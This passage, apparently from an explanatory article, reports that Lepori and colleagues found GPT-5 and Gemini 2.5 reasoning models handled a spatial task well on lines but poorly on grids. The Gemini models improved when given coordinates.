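Lepori and colleagues also tried the second task on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Lepori and colleagues had no access to these models' activations, so the results show that the models often failed to use the layout, but not whether they had represented it.
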